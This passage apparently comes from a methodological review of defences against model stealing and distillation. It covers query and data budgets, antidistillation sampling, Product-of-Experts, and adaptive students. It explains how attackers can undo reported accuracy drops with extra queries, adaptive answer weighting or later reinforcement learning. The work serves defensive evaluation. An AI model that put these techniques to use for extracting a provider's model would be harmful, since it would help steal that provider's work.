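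Defence A doubles the number of queries needed for any given accuracy. For a defence that multiplies this number by k, the drop at n queries is:

drop(n) = S0(n) − S0(n/k)

S0(n) is the substitute's accuracy after n queries to an undefended target. With A, the drop is 20 points at 10,000 queries, 5 points at 40,000 and 2 points at 80,000, although the attacker needs twice as many queries in all three cases. The drop is large where S0(n) rises steeply, so a researcher can often report a larger drop by testing a smaller query budget.

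The SimpleNet copies in Oliynyk's thesis gained almost 22 points between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. If a defence made the attack need five times as many queries, an attacker who stopped at 5,000 would lose that gain, but could recover it with 20,000 more queries, which would cost about $20.

A defence can also delay an attacker considerably while causing only a small drop in accuracy. Attackers who used only top labels against Reverse Sigmoid lost 4 points, and they would need about four times as many queries to make up that loss. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed puzzles that delay the attacker without causing any drop.

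### How many queries a real attacker has

In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues separate the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs. The budget is a limit set by the attacker's money, the provider's rules or the risk of detection, while the number needed depends on the method, for example on when further queries stop improving the substitute. Researchers often confuse the two, so readers cannot tell whether an experiment stopped because the attacker ran out of queries or because more would not have helped. If more would have helped, the defence may only have delayed the attack.

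Query limits vary widely in practice. The review cites a survey of deployed models in which outsiders usually could not query the model at all. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, and some models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries or even fewer than 100. Most experiments on image classifiers use between 10,000 and 50,000 queries. A provider that can limit each customer to 1,000 queries might be satisfied with a defence that doubles the number an attack needs, because the attacker would have to open twice as many accounts. The same defence would do little to hinder the companies that Anthropic accuses of making 16 million exchanges with Claude.

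### One defence against several attackers

Libon and colleagues propose describing an attacker of a language model by three things. The query budget, Q, is the total number of requests. The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile lists what users can send, how the provider processes the answer and what users get back, such as full reasoning or only a summary. Work on the attacker's own computers doesn't count towards either budget, because the provider cannot limit it.

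Separating the number of queries (Q) from the number of distinct prompts (D) makes sense because a good new prompt may need an expert to write it, while sending an old one again costs only the query fee. An attacker with 5,000 prompts can send each one twice with 10,000 queries, but has to choose among them with 2,500. Earlier evaluations, including DistillGuard, set Q equal to D and took D from the size of the benchmark, though neither choice has much to do with what a real attacker can afford.

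Libon and colleagues applied this description to antidistillation sampling, the defence by Savani and colleagues. They kept the original teacher, student and training method, and fixed D at 5,231 problems from GSM8K. They tested the defence at five strengths, all of which left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy.

Savani and colleagues originally compared their defence, antidistillation sampling, with simply making the teacher's word choices more random. With randomness alone, the student ended up less accurate than before distillation only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, this happened while the teacher's accuracy was still 70%. The next table shows how the conclusion changed with the attacker.

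| Assumed attacker | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Original test: sends each prompt once and trains on the answers as received | The student's accuracy falls by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20% |
| Same queries, prompts and interface, but does some extra work locally | The student ends above its accuracy before distillation at all five strengths |
| Also has twice as many queries as prompts | The student recovers almost fully at the three weakest strengths |
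| Also has one more interface feature | The student gains about 5 more points, and recovers almost fully at all five strengths with the larger budgets |

At the three weakest strengths, then, the defence delays the attacker by roughly 5,000 queries. Even at 10 cents per answer, those queries would cost only about $520.

This comparison would be unfair if extra queries also raised the accuracy of a student whose teacher had no defence. Libon and colleagues found that they made almost no difference to such a student. The recovery therefore happened because the defence had less effect, not just because the training set was larger.

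The experiment covers one defence, one student and one set of maths problems. Libon and colleagues did not vary the number of prompts, give the attacker fewer queries than prompts, test a service that summarises its reasoning, or try to find the strongest possible attack. Their results show that the original drop depended on a weak attacker, but other defences might hold up better or worse.

### A budget based on honest users

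If the result depends so much on Q, researchers need a reason to choose one value over another. Libon and colleagues suggest starting from honest users. A defence that makes answers worse forces customers to ask again when an answer is wrong, and a provider has no reason to assume that an attacker will ask less often than a customer. They call the resulting number of queries the matched-utility budget:

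Q = D · average number of attempts an honest user needs to get a correct answer

For example, a defended teacher might answer 90 out of 100 prompts correctly 75% of the time and the other ten 25% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 70%. The easier prompts take 1/0.75, or 1.33, attempts on average and the harder ones take four, so the overall average is 1.6. With 5,231 prompts, the matched-utility budget would be about 8,400 queries. Dividing 1 by the overall accuracy would give only 1.43 attempts per prompt, because it doesn't account for how many attempts the harder prompts take.

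With this budget, the student recovered almost fully at the higher strengths in the tested range. This result is less direct than the others because Libon and colleagues estimated it from students trained with fixed budgets, rather than training new students. They also counted only the prompts that the teacher solved within 16 attempts, over 90% of the total. The true budget would therefore be larger, and probably at least as good for the attacker.

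This budget prevents a stronger defence from looking better just by giving worse answers. When answers are worse, honest users need more attempts, and the attacker then gets those extra attempts too.

But the calculation assumes that users can recognise a wrong answer. A programmer can run the code and see that it fails, but a customer who asks for legal advice may never learn that the advice was wrong. The budget also covers only how often to expect each prompt, not how many prompts an attacker has. And it stays the same if a defence keeps every final answer correct but makes the reasoning unreadable, although a customer who wanted the reasoning may ask repeatedly.

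### Students that adapt

An attacker can also become stronger without sending any more queries. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, study a student that gets the same answers as in the usual test but can rely more on some than on others. They describe the contest as a game:

value of the theft = min over defended teachers [ max over training mixtures ( average usefulness of an answer ) ]

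The teacher moves first, changing its answers to make them less useful for training. The changed answers may differ from its ordinary ones by at most ε, a limit that protects honest users. The student then decides how much weight to give each answer, and the resulting mixture may differ from what the teacher released by at most ρ. If ρ is zero, the student has to weight all answers equally and can't respond to the teacher's changes. Allouah and colleagues call this student passive, and it is the one researchers normally test.

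They compared antidistillation sampling with a defence of their own called Product-of-Experts, in which the teacher chooses each token with a probability proportional to:

(teacher's probability)^(1 − γ) · (stand-in student's probability)^γ

The stand-in is a small model that the provider runs, and γ sets the strength of the defence. The defence makes the teacher less likely to choose words to which the small model assigns low probability, which are often those a student could learn most from. The table gives the drops in percentage points, calculated from averages over three training runs.

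| Task and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 5.1 | 23 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 5.6 | 18 | 7.3 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 0.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 1.7 | 6.2 | 2.4 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by more than four points for each point the teacher lost, but lowered the adaptive student's by only about one, so the method barely passes Oliynyk's minimum test. On MATH the ratio is better, at about three to one, but the drop is 1.8 points with a margin of error of about 2.1, given the reported variation between runs, so it could be due to chance.

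Allouah and colleagues deliberately kept their adaptive student simple. It could not choose its prompts, send more queries or rewrite the answers. They therefore regard its accuracy as a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve, so the defences may protect even less than the last column indicates.

The choice of student also changes which defence looks better. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling does better by five points against the passive student, while Product-of-Experts does better by two against the adaptive student, though that second difference is within the margin of error. Product-of-Experts took 1.6 times as long as an undefended teacher to generate answers, compared with 2.9 times for antidistillation sampling, and a language model rated its reasoning traces higher. Allouah and colleagues recommend judging defences by the accuracy of an adaptive student, the time taken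 to generate answers and the quality of the reasoning.

### Choosing which answers to use

The same problem arises with image classifiers. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to classifiers without ever changing the top label, so the target's accuracy stays the same. A student trained on the altered probabilities loses 17.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10.

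Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that an attacker who trains only on the top labels loses nothing. Their students trained on altered probabilities were 17.1 points less accurate than a label-only student on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. Together with the drops, these figures imply that training on the unaltered probabilities had given only about 0.3 points more accuracy than training on labels on CIFAR-100, and no more on CIFAR-10. An attacker who can choose between probabilities and labels therefore loses at most about 0.3 points, not 17 or 30.

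The probabilities helped the student so little because the targets were extremely confident. On CIFAR-10, the median probability of the top class was above 0.99999, so the other nine probabilities held almost no information. The defence might protect more if a student could learn much more from the target's probabilities than from its labels.

If a provider alters only its answers to suspicious queries, the drop depends on how many of the attacker's queries it recognises. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a test in which the defence altered 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the teacher's answers. Students did about as well with half of the answers altered as with none, and their accuracy fell sharply only when at least 75% were altered. A provider that recognises half of an attacker's queries might therefore get almost none of the reported drop.

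The attacker may also keep training the student after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, reinforcement learning let the student catch up when antidistillation sampling was set to low or mild strength. The student also became more accurate than one that had reinforcement learning without distillation, so the stolen answers had still helped it. It failed to catch up only at the highest strength, which reduced the teacher's performance by 86%. The student had only half a billion parameters and solved only maths problems, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that rival companies train.

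### Who runs the test

Whoever runs a test also decides how hard the attacker tries, and Oliynyk and colleagues warned in their 2023 survey that researchers may favour their own attack or defence. They add that attackers who know about a defence and try to counter it are widely studied in work on adversarial examples, but not yet in work on model stealing, and they call for independent tests. Product-of-Experts also needs an independent test, because Allouah and colleagues designed both the defence and the adaptive student that made it look better.

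A check by other researchers can also show that a drop has a simpler cause than it seemed. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten reasoning traces that Ma and colleagues had published for GSM8K. Rewriting had cut the median length from 240 words to two, and 72% of the traces now had five words or fewer.

A reasoning trace rewritten down to two words contains almost no explanation. Students that Ma and colleagues trained on final answers alone did about as badly as those trained on rewritten traces, so most of the accuracy drop from rewriting could come from withholding the reasoning. A provider can withhold reasoning without a second model to rewrite it, but customers who want an explanation lose it either way.

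In the 2023 survey's comparison of attacks and defences, Oliynyk and colleagues mark a defence as broken by an attack if the attack beats it on at least one dataset, even when the defence was tested on several.

That rule is sensible for someone who wants a defence to work on any model, because a provider whose task resembles the failed case would otherwise be misled. But it also means that the more a defence is tested, the more likely it is to be marked as broken. If a defence has an independent 10% chance of failing on each dataset, its chance of being marked as broken is 10% after one test and 65% after ten. A defence with no recorded failures may have had few tests, and many of the pairs in the survey's comparison have no tests at all. A provider should look at the datasets most like its own task, and treat a failure elsewhere as a reason to test further.

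### The unlimited attacker

A defender could object that if defences must be tested against ever stronger attackers, none can succeed. An attacker with unlimited queries, money and time can defeat any defence, so finding one who wins proves nothing about the defence.

Extra queries help an attacker only if the answers still contain something to learn. At the highest strength of antidistillation sampling that Libon and colleagues tried, extra queries made hardly any difference because the teacher so rarely produced a usable answer, but customers would not want such a teacher either. For defences that leave a service worth paying for, enough queries would often undo much of the accuracy drop.

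It doesn't follow that every budget is equally reasonable. Libon and colleagues propose tying the budget to the attacker's next-best option, such as training a comparable model without stealing. Nobody should spend more on theft than that option costs, which gives an upper limit:

largest sensible Q = (cost of the alternative − cost of training the copy) / price per query

If the alternative costs $60,000, training the copy costs $10,000 and each answer costs 2 cents, the attacker can make 2.5 million queries before copying becomes more expensive than the alternative. A defence succeeds against this attacker if the copy needs 4 million queries to become as good as the alternative, even though a richer or more patient attacker would still succeed. If the copy needs only 1 million, the defence fails, even if it lowered the copy's accuracy by 40 points in a test with 5,000 queries.

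The provider's controls may limit the attacker to fewer queries. If the provider allows 1,000 queries a day per account and usually discovers a group of 50 fraudulent accounts within ten days, the attacker gets about 500,000 queries. The defence that failed at 1 million would then succeed, but only as long as detection stays that fast. The provider should test the defence at this limit and somewhat above it, because attackers may have more accounts than it knows about.

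### What a report of success should state

Libon and colleagues want every claim that a defence works to state the query budget, the data budget and the interface. They also want researchers to test several attackers, and providers to repeat the test whenever they change the interface. They argue that a defence that gives false confidence can be worse than none. That is true if it leads the provider to neglect other protection, or if a regulator accepts it in place of something better. A weak defence may still be worth having if the provider knows it is weak.

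The review by Oliynyk and colleagues shows how far research is from this standard. Only a small share of the 47 papers on image classifiers stated their threat model explicitly, and some described one attacker but tested another. The review's recommendations are for papers on attacks, but most of them apply equally to defences. Combined with the results above, they suggest that a report should state:

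- what the attacker wants, what data they have, and whether the substitute starts from a pretrained model
- what the target returns, and how many prompts and queries the attacker uses, including any spent on checking the substitute
- whether the attacker knows about the defence and adapts to it, and what further training the substitute gets
- the substitute's accuracy with and without the defence at several equal budgets, and how many extra queries would make up the difference
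- the target's accuracy with and without the defence

The same strength setting of a defence can leave the target with very different accuracy, so reporting the setting is no substitute for reporting the accuracy. Allouah and colleagues ran antidistillation sampling at the same setting with two different stand-in students. The target's accuracy on GSM8K was 82% with the larger student and 21% with the smaller one.

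With 5,238 GSM8K prompts and one answer to each, antidistillation sampling lowers the accuracy of a student with 3 billion parameters from 57% to 34% if the student is passive, but only to about 52% if it adapts. The defence also lowers the teacher's accuracy from 87% to 82%. A provider can do little with the statement that the defence "lowers a student's accuracy by 23 points", which is correct only for the passive student. The fuller results still don't show how long the defence delays an attacker, which would require results for more than one query budget.
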